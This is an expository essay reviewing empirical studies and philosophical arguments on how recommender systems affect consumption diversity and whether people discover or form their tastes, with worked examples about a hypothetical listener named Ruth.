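Studies of real services mostly record what people consume, and often measure how diverse it is. Diversity can rise for each person while falling across the service as a whole. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, give the example of four users who each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. If recommendations lead all four to consume both A and B instead, each person's consumption becomes more varied, but the group's becomes more concentrated. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reviews research on this pattern and describes the findings as often conflicting.

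Holtz and colleagues found roughly the opposite in an experiment on Spotify in April and May 2019. The 852,937 subscribers in the experiment had never played a podcast on the service, and all of them saw a row called "Podcasts to Try". For some, a neural network chose the ten podcasts based on their music listening and demographic data. The others saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country.

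In one experiment, personalised suggestions raised podcast streams per user by 28.9%. The paper's abstract also reports that they reduced the diversity of each person's listening, measured by the entropy of the podcast categories, by 11.51%. That figure covers only people who played at least one podcast, and personalisation increased the number of those people by 36%. The listeners who received personalised suggestions were therefore not comparable with those who didn't, and the researchers state in the body of the paper that the diversity result is not causal.

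Across everyone in the experiment, diversity rose by 21.16%, largely because people who play nothing count as having zero diversity. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast under either system. Their diversity fell by 0.070 on the entropy scale, although this estimate depends on statistical assumptions about who those people were.

People with personalised suggestions also played 10.5% more podcasts from other parts of the app, such as search, which the experiment had not changed. Among people who listened this way, the podcasts they played there were also slightly less diverse. Holtz and colleagues suggest in their discussion that recommendations may therefore affect preferences.

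The researchers' own follow-up gives little support to this idea. Over the next two and a half months, the differences between the groups shrank quickly, and some disappeared. The researchers conclude in an appendix that brief exposure does not seem to affect what people seek out in the long term. But the follow-up was not a clean test of lasting change, because Spotify removed the row for a time and then gave the personalised version to everyone in late May. That would have made the groups more alike even if the first suggestions had changed some people's tastes.

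### Music on Spotify

A second Spotify study covers far more people but is weaker evidence of cause and effect. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million users in July 2019 for *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*. They represented songs as vectors, placing songs that often share a playlist close together, and measured diversity by how similar each person's songs were to that person's average. By this measure, someone who alternates between funk and Gregorian chant has more diverse tastes than someone who alternates between two Beatles songs.

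For the vast majority of listeners, the music they chose themselves was more diverse than music from algorithmic playlists, radio and other programmed sources. People whose listening became more diverse over a year tended to move away from programmed sources.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* cites a study by Anderson and colleagues for the claim that recommendations reduce listening diversity over time, but they are careful not to claim this. People may instead use recommendations when they want more of the same and search when they want something different. The study's randomised experiment tests how people with broad and narrow listening respond to different recommendations, not whether recommendations narrow listening.

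The researchers also found that the diversity of a person's listening was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between July 2018 and July 2019. Tastes may still have changed, because a listener who moved from a narrow range of folk to an equally narrow range of metal would have the same diversity score in both years.

Joining Spotify may have broadened people's listening. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) reports that people listened to a larger set of music after adopting the service and that, after accounting for this growth, their listening became less like other people's. These results also describe consumption, and they reflect the whole service, including its huge catalogue, not just its recommendations.

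### Two months of improvements at Netflix

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which found small effects. Netflix froze its recommender for one group of subscribers and kept improving it for another. The experiment ran for 60 days between February and April 2025 and involved about 8.5 million people.

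| Measure | Effect of the improvements |
|---|---|
| Viewing hours | +0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Different titles played per person | +1.2% |
| Concentration of recommendations | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays | −1.2% |

Concentration here is the sum of the squared shares of all titles, so it is high when a few hits dominate. The improved recommender moved people away from the most popular 5% of titles and towards moderately popular ones but hardly changed the share of the least popular half. This is the opposite of the growing sameness in Chaney's simulation, at least for a mature system that is still improving.

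Both groups had personalised recommendations throughout, so the experiment measures the effect of two months of engineering, not the effect of having recommendations at all. Aridor and colleagues explain the results with a model in which people's tastes stay fixed and the recommender gets better at finding titles that suit them. The data fit this explanation, but the researchers did not test whether anyone's taste had changed.

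### Is it getting harder to leave a genre?

Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, tried to measure preference change more directly, using about 51 million Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. He used Barrier-to-Exit, which Rakova and Chowdhury proposed in 2019 to measure how much effort a person must make to show a recommender that her preferences have changed.

The calculation starts with a score for each reader's interest in a category in each period, which is the sum of her book ratings, each weighted by how well the book fits the category. Her normal range is within two standard deviations of her recent average. If her score rises above this range and later falls below it, she has changed her preference. The barrier is the sum of her scores between the rise and the fall. For example, if Ruth's score for crime novels rises above her range in spring and falls below it in winter,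 with scores of 4, 3 and 4 in between, her barrier is 11.

After adjusting for how many books people rated, Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by about 1.8% a year, which compounds to about 43% over 20 years (1.018²⁰ ≈ 1.43). He interprets the growth as evidence that changing preferences became harder for the readers he analysed, but says he has not found conclusive evidence of manipulation.

His caution is justified. The data do not include browsing and purchases, which Amazon's recommender relies on heavily. They also contain few observations from the early years and no comparison group without recommendations. The trend could reflect changes in Amazon's catalogue or in why people write reviews. The measure is also ambiguous, because a reader who keeps giving crime novels good ratings before losing interest may simply have been enjoying them.

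The sample is also very unusual, because only about 50,000 of roughly 15 million reviewers had rated enough books, and changed enough, to have a barrier. A reader whose recommendations kept her in one genre for twenty years would not have changed enough to be included, so the data exclude the people for whom leaving a genre was hardest.

Rystrøm also describes a 2014 study of MovieLens by Nguyen and colleagues, which found that the diversity of the films users saw declined slightly over time. The decline was smaller for people who followed the recommendations than for those who did not.

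## How people learn their tastes by trying things

Ruth's choices can also change through preference discovery, which means learning from experience about a taste she already has. She may always have had a taste for Bulgarian choirs without knowing it, because she had never heard one. After she hears one, the record of her choices will change even though her taste has not.

People may have stable preferences but not fully know them until they have made choices and experienced the results. The economist Charles Plott proposed this idea, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), as an alternative to economic theory's usual assumption that people know what they like. Under this hypothesis, people's choices may be erratic at first and become more consistent as they learn. Some experiments fit this account. In 2006 Gijs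 van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker had people choose repeatedly between gambles, and a well-known inconsistency became less common only when people saw the outcome of each choice.

### The cost of trying something new

Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018), in *Preference Discovery*, argue that even a perfectly rational person would leave some of her tastes undiscovered. To try something new, she has to give up something she already knows she likes. In return, she can choose the new thing again if she likes it.

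Suppose Ruth can buy three units of food each day. Bread is worth 65 points a unit to her. She thinks an unfamiliar fruit has a one-third chance of being worth 80 and a two-thirds chance of being worth 50, which averages 60. If she tries one unit of it instead of bread, she therefore loses 5 points on average. If the fruit turns out to be worth 80, she can buy three units whenever the shop has it again and gain 45 points each time. Because the chance of this is one-third, she gains 15 points on average each time the fruit reappears, so she should try it if it will appear even once more.

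If she thinks the chance of 80 is only one in ten, the fruit's average value is 53, and she should expect to lose 12 points by trying it. Each later appearance is now worth only 4.5 points, so trying it is worthwhile only if the fruit will appear at least three more times. If it will appear fewer times than that, she is right not to try it, and she will never find out whether she likes it.

The same reasoning implies that people discover fewer of their tastes if they are impatient, poor or averse to risk. People are also less likely to try things that are expensive, look unpromising or have to be bought in large amounts.

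### An experiment with invented fruit

Delaney and colleagues tested the theory with an online game that 646 people completed in February 2018. In each round, players spent a budget of three or six units on bread, worth 65 points a unit, and on whichever of ten invented fruits were available. Five of the fruits had a 25% chance of appearing in each round and the other five had a 50% chance. The game lasted 10 or 20 rounds, and players earned a dollar for every 1,000 points.

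The researchers gave each fruit a random value between 50 and 80 for each player. At first the player saw only an estimate, which was off by a random amount of up to 25, or up to 49 for some players. After she bought a unit, the software showed her the true value. Because the fruits were invented, the researchers knew each player's "tastes" exactly, which they could not have known with real food.

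| At the end of the game | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Players who had tried everything | 15.9% | 50.2% |
| Players who had tried every fruit better than bread | 25.9% | 57.9% |
| Players who had tried every fruit that looked better than bread at the start | 59.4% | 89.3% |
| Average error in believed values, in points | −2.9 | −2.0 |
| Last-round earnings as a share of the maximum | 90.7% | 95.4% |

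Some of the ten-round players left a fruit untried only because it never appeared. A fruit with a 25% chance of appearing in each round has a 5.6% chance of never appearing in ten rounds, so at least one of the five rarer fruits would never have appeared for about a quarter of these players. Over 20 rounds this would happen to fewer than 2% of players, yet half of the 20-round players still left something untried. Most had stopped exploring by the end, and 97% tried nothing new in the last round.

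The errors that lasted were mostly underestimates. Suppose two fruits are both worth 70, but Ruth's starting guesses are 90 and 50. She buys the first and learns that it is worth 70. She doesn't buy the second because bread looks better, so she never learns that the fruit is worth more than bread. The starting guesses in the game were right on average, but experience corrected overestimates more often than underestimates.

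About a third of the players in each version had tried every fruit that looked better than bread but had missed at least one that was actually better. They had no obvious reason to try anything else, so they could have kept losing points however long the game lasted. A preference model might predict these players' choices very accurately because they have settled into a routine, but that routine does not show that they know what they like.

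The losses at the end look small because the scale is compressed. Given the range of values and how often the fruits appeared, someone who bought only bread would have earned about 88% of the maximum. Undiscovered tastes do not explain the whole loss. Players earned nothing in about 6% of rounds, for example because they failed to choose within a minute. In 21% of choices, they picked an item they had tried before even though they knew that another available item was better.

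The theory also predicts that people with more rounds ahead of them should explore more from the start. But the 20-round players tried fewer of the available goods in the first round than the 10-round players, and overtook them later. Delaney and colleagues have no explanation for this.

### Working out what one liked

Players in this game learned a fruit's exact value by buying it once. When Ruth enjoys a clip of her favourite presenter baking a cake, it is harder for her to tell what she liked, because it may have been the baking, the presenter or both.

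Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, treat this as a problem of statistical estimation. In their model, a person's enjoyment of an item is a baseline, plus her taste for each attribute the item has, plus random noise. She estimates her tastes from everything she has tried so far:

estimated tastes = (X′X)⁻¹ X′(u − a)

variance of the estimates = s² (X′X)⁻¹

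- X is a table with a row for each item she has tried and a column for each attribute. In the simplest case, an entry is 1 if the item has the attribute and 0 if not.
- X′ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped.
- u is the list of how much she enjoyed each item.
- a is the baseline, her enjoyment of an item with none of the attributes. The model assumes she knows it, and she subtracts it from every entry in u.
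- s² is the variance of the noise, which includes things like moods and headaches.
- ⁻¹ stands for the inverse of a matrix, which plays the role that division plays for ordinary numbers.

The diagonal entries of X′X count how often she has met each attribute, and the other entries count how often she has met two attributes together. The first formula is ordinary least squares, which finds the tastes that best fit her past enjoyment. The diagonal entries of the second formula are the variances of these estimates, so a small entry means that she knows that taste precisely.

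Suppose Ruth has watched four clips, all of the presenter baking, and enjoyed them on average 3 points more than the baseline. Then all four entries of X′X are 4, and the matrix has no inverse. Her taste for baking could be 3 and her taste for the presenter 0, or the other way round, or they could be 5 and −2. Watching more clips of the same kind would not help her tell which of these is right.

She now watches a fifth clip, in which somebody else bakes, and enjoys it by 1 point more than the baseline. Her estimates become 1 for baking and 2 for the presenter. The calculation for the variances is:

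X′X = [5, 4; 4, 4]

(X′X)⁻¹ = [1, −1; −1, 1.25]

Ruth's estimate of her taste for baking rests entirely on the fifth clip, so its variance is s², the variance of a single experience. To estimate her taste for the presenter, she subtracts that one result from the average of the other four, which adds a quarter of s² and brings the variance to 1.25 × s². If she had started with forty clips of the presenter baking instead of four, the variance for baking would be the same, and the variance for the presenter would fall only to 1.025 × s².

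She would have learned much more from five clips with one attribute each, such as three of other people baking and two of the presenter chatting. The variances would then be about 0.33s² for baking and 0.5s² for the presenter. Della Lena and colleagues prove that the most efficient plan in the long run is to try each attribute on its own, equally often.

### Surprises that spread

In the model, a person revises her estimates whenever an item is better or worse than she expected, and this can change her estimates for attributes the item did not have. Suppose that after the five clips Ruth watches another clip of somebody else baking. She expects a score of 1 and gets 2. Her estimate for baking rises from 1 to 1.5, and her estimate for the presenter falls from 2 to 1.5 because she now gives baking more of the credit for the first four clips.

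Della Lena and colleagues illustrate this with 680 films, treating 121 actors as the attributes and box-office takings as a measure of the audience's enjoyment. Cate Blanchett appeared in *Thor: Ragnarok* in 2017, and the film's success lowered the estimates for Robert Downey Jr. and Leonardo DiCaprio, who weren't in it. Daniel Radcliffe and Rupert Grint had appeared in exactly the same films in these data, so the method could not estimate their effects separately. They offer this as an illustration, not as evidence that audiences learn this way.

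### Which clip teaches the most

What Ruth learns from her next clip depends on what she has already seen. The table starts from her first five clips, four of the presenter baking and one of somebody else baking, and shows how precisely she would know her two tastes after one more. Variances are given as multiples of s².

| Sixth clip | Variance, baking | Variance, presenter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
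| None | 1 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| The presenter baking | 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Somebody else baking | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| The presenter chatting | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.11 |

A fifth clip of the presenter baking would teach her almost nothing about whether she likes the presenter or the baking. Della Lena and colleagues call this kind of exposure "popularity-biased" because it repeats the combinations already most common in a person's history. They prove that, among items of equal size, it is the most effective way to slow learning that requires no knowledge of the person's tastes.

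"Correlation-breaking" exposure instead separates attributes that usually come together, which speeds up learning the most in a single step. In Ruth's case, the ideal item would contain baking and a negative amount of the presenter. A negative amount makes sense for some attributes, such as a jumper with less wool than usual, but a video service can only approximate it by favouring things that rarely appear with what she has already seen. The clip of the presenter chatting does this well. The best choice can change after every item, because each one alters the pattern of what she has seen.

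The researchers connect their result with lists such as Netflix's "Top 10", but in their model "popular" means common in Ruth's own history. A hit that millions of other people have watched may be new to her, and she may learn a lot from it. Such lists slow her learning only if the hits resemble what she already watches.

A service that knew both Ruth's true tastes and her mistakes about them could keep her from learning what she likes. Suppose she thinks her tastes are 1 for baking and 2 for the presenter, but they are really 2 and 1. A clip of the presenter baking gives her 3 points on average, as she expects. If the service shows her nothing else, she will have no reason to correct either mistake. Few services could know all this about one person, though Della Lena and colleagues suggest that surveys and market experiments could reveal the tastes of an average customer.

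Their results are theorems about an ideal learner who remembers everything she has tried and weighs it all correctly. Real people probably learn less efficiently, but they would face the same difficulty, because nobody can separate the effects of two things she has only experienced together.

### Following a system that knows more

If learning takes so much effort, Ruth may be better off letting the recommender choose. Rafieian and Zuo show in *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning* that relying on a recommender can be rational even if searching takes no time or effort and the user has perfect self-control.

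Their argument depends on what people can know about a film before they watch it. Ruth can see its genre and length, but not whether it has a surprise ending she would love. The recommender has ratings from people who have already watched the film, and those ratings partly reflect the ending. So the recommender may predict her enjoyment better than she can, even if she knows her tastes perfectly.

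Rafieian and Zuo measure the quality of choices by regret, which is the enjoyment a person would have got from the best available item minus the enjoyment she got from the one chosen, added up over time. They prove that the benefit of following the system, compared with choosing alone, has a lower limit:

benefit after T films ≥ gT − √(2s²rHT)

Here g is the average amount Ruth loses per film because she can't see everything in advance, and s² is again the noise variance. The system uses r dimensions to describe people's tastes, and H is the entropy, using natural logarithms, of its initial beliefs about which film is best for her. The first term grows in proportion to the number of films and the second only with its square root, so the benefit eventually becomes positive.

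For films, Rafieian and Zuo use 0.5 for s and 40 for r. Suppose there are 1,000 films and the system starts with no information about which is best for Ruth, so H is about 6.9. If she loses half a star per film by choosing alone, the formula guarantees a benefit only after 553 films, or after 139 if she loses a whole star. These are worst-case figures, so the system could start to help much sooner.

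The proof also assumes that the system maximises Ruth's enjoyment rather than, for example, her viewing time. Rafieian and Zuo make this assumption to isolate the effect of the system's extra information.

### Better films, worse choosers

Following good recommendations may leave Ruth less able to choose without them. To measure this, Rafieian and Zuo define counterfactual regret, the regret she would have if she had to choose without the system, using only what she had learned so far. Suppose the best film on offer is one she would give 5 stars. The system recommends one she would give 4, and on her own she would have picked one she would give 3. Her regret is 5 minus 4, or 1, and her counterfactual regret is 5 minus 3, or 2.

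The researchers tested this using about a million MovieLens ratings. They selected 400 people who had each rated more than 420 films and, for each person, set aside 20 of those films at random. Because they knew how the person had rated all 20, they could calculate the regret of any choice among them.

They then simulated two ways of working through the person's other films. A "self-exploring" viewer chooses for herself, using each film's average rating and its tags, such as "good soundtrack", from a set of 50. She starts by assuming her tastes are average. Before each choice, she draws one possible set of tastes at random from her current beliefs and picks the film that suits it best, so she explores more when she is less certain. A "dependent" viewer watches whatever a matrix factorisation model recommends. After every film, both viewers use the real person's rating to update their beliefs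 about their own tastes.

The recommender soon chose better than a simulated viewer who knew from the start how much she liked each tag. It helped people with moderately unusual tastes the most. Average ratings already worked well for people with mainstream tastes, and the recommender could learn little from other people's ratings about those with very unusual tastes.

But the dependent viewers learned less about themselves. When they had to choose alone, their regret was higher than that of the self-exploring viewers, who had always chosen alone. Rafieian and Zuo suggest that a good recommender soon settles on a narrow set of films, which gives the viewer too little variety to learn from. Ruth has the same problem with her four clips of the presenter baking.

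The researchers also report that the self-exploring viewers' beliefs moved further from their starting point. Beliefs can move a long way without becoming more accurate, so this is weaker evidence than counterfactual regret, which compares choices with real ratings.

Ruth may lose nothing from the lost learning if she always has a recommender that serves her well. She would lose out if she moved to a service with no record of her, or if the company changed what its system maximised, because she would be less able to notice that the recommendations had got worse.

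### Recommendations with days off

Rafieian and Zuo's remedy is to make the recommender unavailable at random times. Viewers then have to explore by choosing for themselves, and they learn from the results.

Rafieian and Zuo simulated different probabilities of the system being unavailable. At 30%, viewers chose about as well on their own as the self-exploring viewers did, and their overall regret stayed close to that of viewers who always followed the system. Some of these mixed policies beat complete independence on both measures, so the researchers see them as a better option than banning personalised recommendations.

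The 30% figure is less certain than it looks because the main text defines the probability as the chance that the system is unavailable, while the pseudocode in the appendix uses it as the chance that the system is available. The simulated viewers also accept the interruptions and choose carefully each time, but a real viewer might pick the first thing she sees or open another app that still has recommendations. Ruth could try the idea without the service's help by choosing for herself on, say, two evenings a week.

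### Simulated learners and real ones

The learning in the MovieLens test was simulated. The ratings were real, but the researchers supplied the starting beliefs, the method of choosing films and the rule for updating beliefs. The simulated viewers also had less information about films than most people do, because the simulation left out trailers, reviews and friends' advice. Rafieian and Zuo call for a long-run randomised experiment to check their findings.

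They also assume that people learn about their tastes only by consuming things, never from the recommendations themselves. A field experiment on MovieLens suggests that people also learn from recommendations. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) asked users what they expected of films they had not seen, and varied which films the site recommended. Recommendations changed these expectations and made users less uncertain, and the expectations helped explain what users watched. A later version of the study, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* by Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, found that this information influenced choices more than drawing attention to a film did. The effect was strongest among less experienced users.

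The experiment involved real people, but it measured their beliefs about particular films. Someone may learn from a prediction of 4.5 stars that she will probably like a film, but not what she likes about such films. She might then still choose badly without the predictions.

Personalisation can also distort what people learn about things other than their tastes. In *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence*, Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner used an algorithm that profiled each participant by how often she looked at each dimension of the items. They concluded that personalised information can lead people to generalise wrongly and be too sure of themselves. If the same holds for tastes, Ruth might know little about what she likes outside her usual viewing, yet be confident that she knows it well.

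These models all assume that a person's tastes stay fixed while she discovers them. The invented fruits had fixed values by design, and both Della Lena and colleagues and Rafieian and Zuo treat true preferences as constant. This simplification is reasonable for a single bite of fruit but less plausible for music, where people often need several plays to warm to a song. If Ruth dislikes the Bulgarian choir at first and loves it by the tenth hearing, the listening itself may have given her the taste, whereas these models imply that she had it all along and her first impression was a poor estimate of it.

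## The argument that exploration forms preferences

Preference formation means coming to have a taste that one did not have before. If it is common, a person who tries new things is partly making her tastes as well as learning about them, and a recommender that selects what she tries influences what she will come to like. Philosophers and psychologists have defended different parts of this idea. Put together, they make an argument in five steps:

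1. For many goods, a person has no settled preference before she has experienced them.
2. Which experiences she has helps determine which preference she ends up with.
3. Choosing what to try, and judging it, is part of forming her tastes.
4. A recommender fitted to her present preferences selects many of those experiences.
5. So its accuracy about her present preferences does not show that it serves her well, and it may close off preferences that she would have formed and valued.

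Suppose a friend lends Ruth a recording of a Bulgarian choir. She finds it harsh, because the singers hold notes so close together that they clash and the rhythms are irregular. Her friend tells her to listen to it for ten evenings. By the fourth she can follow the separate voices, and by the tenth she loves it. A year later she travels to hear such choirs and finds some of her old folk albums a little bland.

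### Preferences that depend on the question

The main evidence for step 1 comes from experiments on choice, which the psychologist Slovic reviews in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). He thinks people often construct their preferences while answering questions about them. He compares these preferences to the pitches of a baseball umpire who says they are nothing until he calls them.

He and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this on gamblers at a Las Vegas casino, using pairs of bets like this one:

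| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12, for 12 chips | 1/12, for 24 chips | +9 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12, for 79 chips | 10/12, for 5 chips | +9 chips |

The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot. Slovic argues that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards imprecisely, whereas people making a choice focus more on the probabilities.

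The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this finding in 1979 but reproduced it instead. (Plott later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis.) Similar reversals occur outside gambling. When Irwin and colleagues asked people about cleaner air and a better computer, 41% chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer.

These experiments suggest that people often have no fixed ranking of unfamiliar options. If Ruth has never heard the choir, whether she prefers it to a documentary may depend on how somebody asks her. But the experiments measure answers that people give within minutes, not lasting preferences such as a love of choral music. Slovic applies the idea to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, so it does not cover most everyday preferences.

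The reversals also disappeared in two market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Under Plott's hypothesis, this happened because people had learned what they really preferred. But they may equally well have settled on one of several possible rankings to avoid the penalties.

### What experience can change

The philosopher L. A. Paul distinguishes two ways a new experience can change a person. In an epistemic transformation, the person learns what something is like, which she could not have learned from descriptions. In a personal transformation, the experience changes what she cares about. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), Paul uses the example of an offer to become a vampire. You can't know what it is like until you are one, and by then you will have a vampire's desires. Your vampire friends all recommend it, but the change may have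 distorted their judgement. Paul's main real-life example is having a child.

Only personal transformation supports step 2, because learning what the choir sounds like could simply have uncovered a taste that Ruth already had.

Paul is mostly concerned with momentous choices that are hard to reverse. She says a new kind of food or book may be a minor case, because a person who dislikes it can move on. One evening with a choir is surely minor too. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* uses the example of love to explain how small steps can add up. Smiling at a new acquaintance is not transformative, nor is having coffee or dinner together, but after some decades the relationship has changed what both people want from life. Ruth's tenth hearing likewise differs little from her ninth. Because no single play seems important, she may never stop to consider how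 the whole series might change her taste.

The mere exposure effect and the Deezer data suggest that liking can grow with repetition, but step 2 also requires that different experiences would have led to a different taste. The loan from Ruth's friend helped determine which taste she formed if a loan of free jazz, heard with the same patience, would have made her a jazz lover who never took to choirs.

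### Choosing for oneself

The philosopher John Stuart Mill gives the classic defence of step 3 in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argues that society should allow "different experiments of living". He gives several reasons for not simply following custom. Other people's experience may have been too narrow, or they may have drawn the wrong lessons from it. Their conclusions may also be right for them but wrong for you. Even if a custom suits you, following it only because it is the custom gives you no practice in judging or desiring what is best. Mill thinks these abilities, like muscles, improve only with use.

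Personalisation is a good answer to most of this, because the recommender draws on the experience of millions of people and gives more weight to those who resemble Ruth. Mill writes that a man can't get a coat to fit unless it is made to measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and a streaming service offers something like both. But ten evenings with a choir may change Ruth's tastes, whereas wearing a coat doesn't change a person's measurements. Ruth also has to do her own practising, which the service can't do for her.

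Mill thinks people start with tendencies and develop them by using them, which puts him somewhere between the view that people discover their preferences and the view that they form them. In *On Liberty*, he compares human nature to a tree that grows according to its own inward forces, and warns that people who never follow their nature eventually have none to follow. But the book is also about freedom from social pressure, and nobody is pressuring Ruth to watch baking clips. Applying Mill to her case requires extending his point about practice from people who follow custom to people who choose what is convenient.

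*The Power of Algorithms to Redefine Human Autonomy* (2024) adds that people can develop the ability to evaluate their preferences critically only if they have a wide and meaningful range of options. Ruth can hardly judge whether folk ballads are worth spending most of her evenings on if she has heard no other kind of music.

In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses a student who takes a music class to learn to value music she does not yet appreciate. The student's present tastes give her little reason to listen, and she can't fully appreciate the reason she hopes to have later. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate a value the person only partly grasps. Ruth, for example, is not enjoying the choir on the third evening, but she suspects that her friend hears something in it that she is missing. She keeps listening and checks whether she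 can follow more than she could the night before.

Many tastes form without such effort. Ruth got used to baking clips because they were playing when she came back from the phone. In a popular essay, *Taste Used to Be Cultivated; Now It Is Led*, Cooperman (2024) argues that forming one's taste means reading, sipping, comparing and revisiting, and that nobody can outsource this work. Yet one of her own examples is New Mexico, which she came to love even though she hadn't wanted to go and somebody or something else got her there.

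Step 3 therefore applies to the tastes that people work at, which may be the ones they value most. The point about accuracy in step 5 does not depend on step 3, which concerns a separate possible loss. Even a service that led Ruth straight to the choir might deprive her of the work through which she learned to hear it.

### How accuracy can keep something off the screen

Step 4 is about recommenders. Suppose that listeners with histories like Ruth's have a 50% chance of finishing an unfamiliar folk ballad and a 10% chance of finishing a first choir track, but that 40% of them would come to love the choir if they heard it on ten evenings. A model that predicts the next response perfectly will rank the ballad first. If the service always plays the highest-ranked item, Ruth never hears the choir, so she never gets the ten evenings of listening that might lead her to love it.

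The model has made no mistake here. The choir would appear only if the model overestimated Ruth's chance of finishing the track, or if the service aimed at something other than her next response. The model's predictions will probably stay accurate, because Ruth will go on liking ballads. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* cites an argument by Wagner and colleagues that algorithmic systems can reshape what they are supposed to measure. In Ruth's case, an accuracy score could stay high partly because the system gave her taste no chance to change.

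This example shows how a recommender could keep a taste from developing, but not how often that happens. Ruth can also find things through friends, the radio or a search box. And a service may deliberately recommend items it is unsure she will like, or reward its model for outcomes over months.

### Which Ruth should the service please?

If tastes change, a designer has to decide whether to serve the person who is using the service now or the person she could become. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who works on decision theory, proposes a way to weigh them in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). A person should value an outcome at a weighted average of the values that her past, present and future selves give it. With only a present and a later self, the formula is:

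overall value = w × value to present self + (1 − w) × value to later self

Suppose Ruth rates a year of documentaries at 8 out of 10 and would still rate it at 8 after watching them. She rates a year of choral music at 4 now, but would rate it at 10 after spending a year on it. If her present rating has weight w and her later rating has weight 1 − w, the documentaries score 8 for any w. The choral music scores 10 − 6w, which is higher than 8 if w is less than one-third. A service fitted only to her present preferences in effect sets w to 1.

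Ruth can't be sure that she will come to love the choir. Suppose the chance is 40%, and that if she doesn't, she returns to documentaries and both selves rate the year at 7.8 because of the wasted evenings. Trying the choir then scores 8.68 − 2.4w on average, so it is worthwhile if w is below about 0.28. This condition is only slightly stricter than before because a failed attempt lowers the year's rating so little.

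Ruth's viewing record doesn't determine w. The formula also requires ratings that mean the same thing to both selves, and a forecast of what the later self will think. Pettigrew treats that forecast as another uncertainty to average over. Paul is more doubtful, because other people can tell Ruth what an experience was like for them, but not what it will be like for her.

The same calculation would also favour baking clips if watching them for thirty evenings would lead Ruth to rate baking at 10. Averaging her selves' ratings does not distinguish a taste she worked for from one a service pushed on her, so the method needs a test of whether a changed preference is her own.

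### The case for stable tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) propose instead that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". One of their main examples is learning to love good music.

In their theory, people don't ultimately want recordings or concert tickets. They want things like music appreciation, which they produce for themselves out of time and skill:

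music appreciation = f(listening time, musical skill)

Skill grows with past listening, and Stigler and Becker call it a form of "consumption capital". On her first evening, an hour of the choir might give Ruth 2 units of appreciation, while an hour of documentaries gives her 4 units of something she values equally. After ten hours of practice, an hour of the choir gives her 6. A unit of appreciation now takes her 10 minutes instead of 30, while a unit from documentaries still takes 15. She switches because the choir now takes less time per unit, though what she ultimately values has stayed the same.

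The theory also explains why Ruth would persevere. Over her first ten hours of listening, she loses 20 units compared with watching documentaries. If her skill then jumps to the new level, she gains 2 units an hour and makes up the loss after ten more hours. She will accept the unpleasant evenings for the sake of the later gain if she looks far enough ahead. As long as she can estimate that gain, she doesn't need Callard's half-understood reasons.

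Stigler and Becker use this theory to explain why young people take up new things more readily than old people: they have more years in which to benefit from them. The theory also predicts that if the price goes up, people will cut back a lot on habits that build skill, such as music, and only a little on harmful addictions such as heroin. It treats advertising as changing what people believe they will get from a product, not what they want. A recommender could be treated the same way, as a source of information that also saves search time.

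The two economists admit that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and ask readers to judge it by how useful it is. They would also welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. For Ruth, part of the answer would be that her friend lent her choral music rather than jazz, so she built up her skill in listening to choirs. If so, most of step 2 holds even under the stable-tastes theory, because her experiences determine which skills she has, and therefore what she will enjoy and choose.

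On a more familiar rival view, exploration only uncovers preferences people already had. In one sense this has to be true. If Ruth loves the choir after ten evenings, she must already have been disposed to love it after ten evenings. But she may also have been disposed to love free jazz after ten evenings, or baking after thirty. If uncovering means acting on one of many such dispositions, what she tries still helps determine which of them becomes a taste. The view is a real alternative to step 2 only if it claims that she already had a definite ranking of choirs and jazz that listening could reveal but not change.

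### What evidence could separate the views

An essay in Mises Daily, published by an institute that promotes free-market economics, objects that Stigler and Becker rule out changes of taste by definition, because they call them changes in consumption capital. The objection holds in a simple case. Suppose Ruth's enjoyment equals her hours of listening multiplied by a number that grows with past listening. One economist calls that number her skill and says her taste is fixed, while another calls it the strength of her taste. Both predict the same choices in every situation, so no listening record or price experiment could settle the dispute.

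Some other observations could help distinguish between three views, which the table compares in simple form: that people discover fixed tastes, that they have fixed tastes and build skill, and that they form new tastes.

| Observation | Fixed and discovered | Fixed, with growing skill | Formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| She chooses the choir more often after ten hearings | Expected | Expected | Expected |
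| Enjoyment of the same piece, reported after each hearing, rises on average | Not expected | Expected | Expected |
| People randomly started on choirs or jazz still prefer different music after hearing plenty of both | Not expected | Only if their skills still differ | Possible |
| Enjoyment rises although tests of listening skill show no improvement | Not expected | Not expected | Possible |

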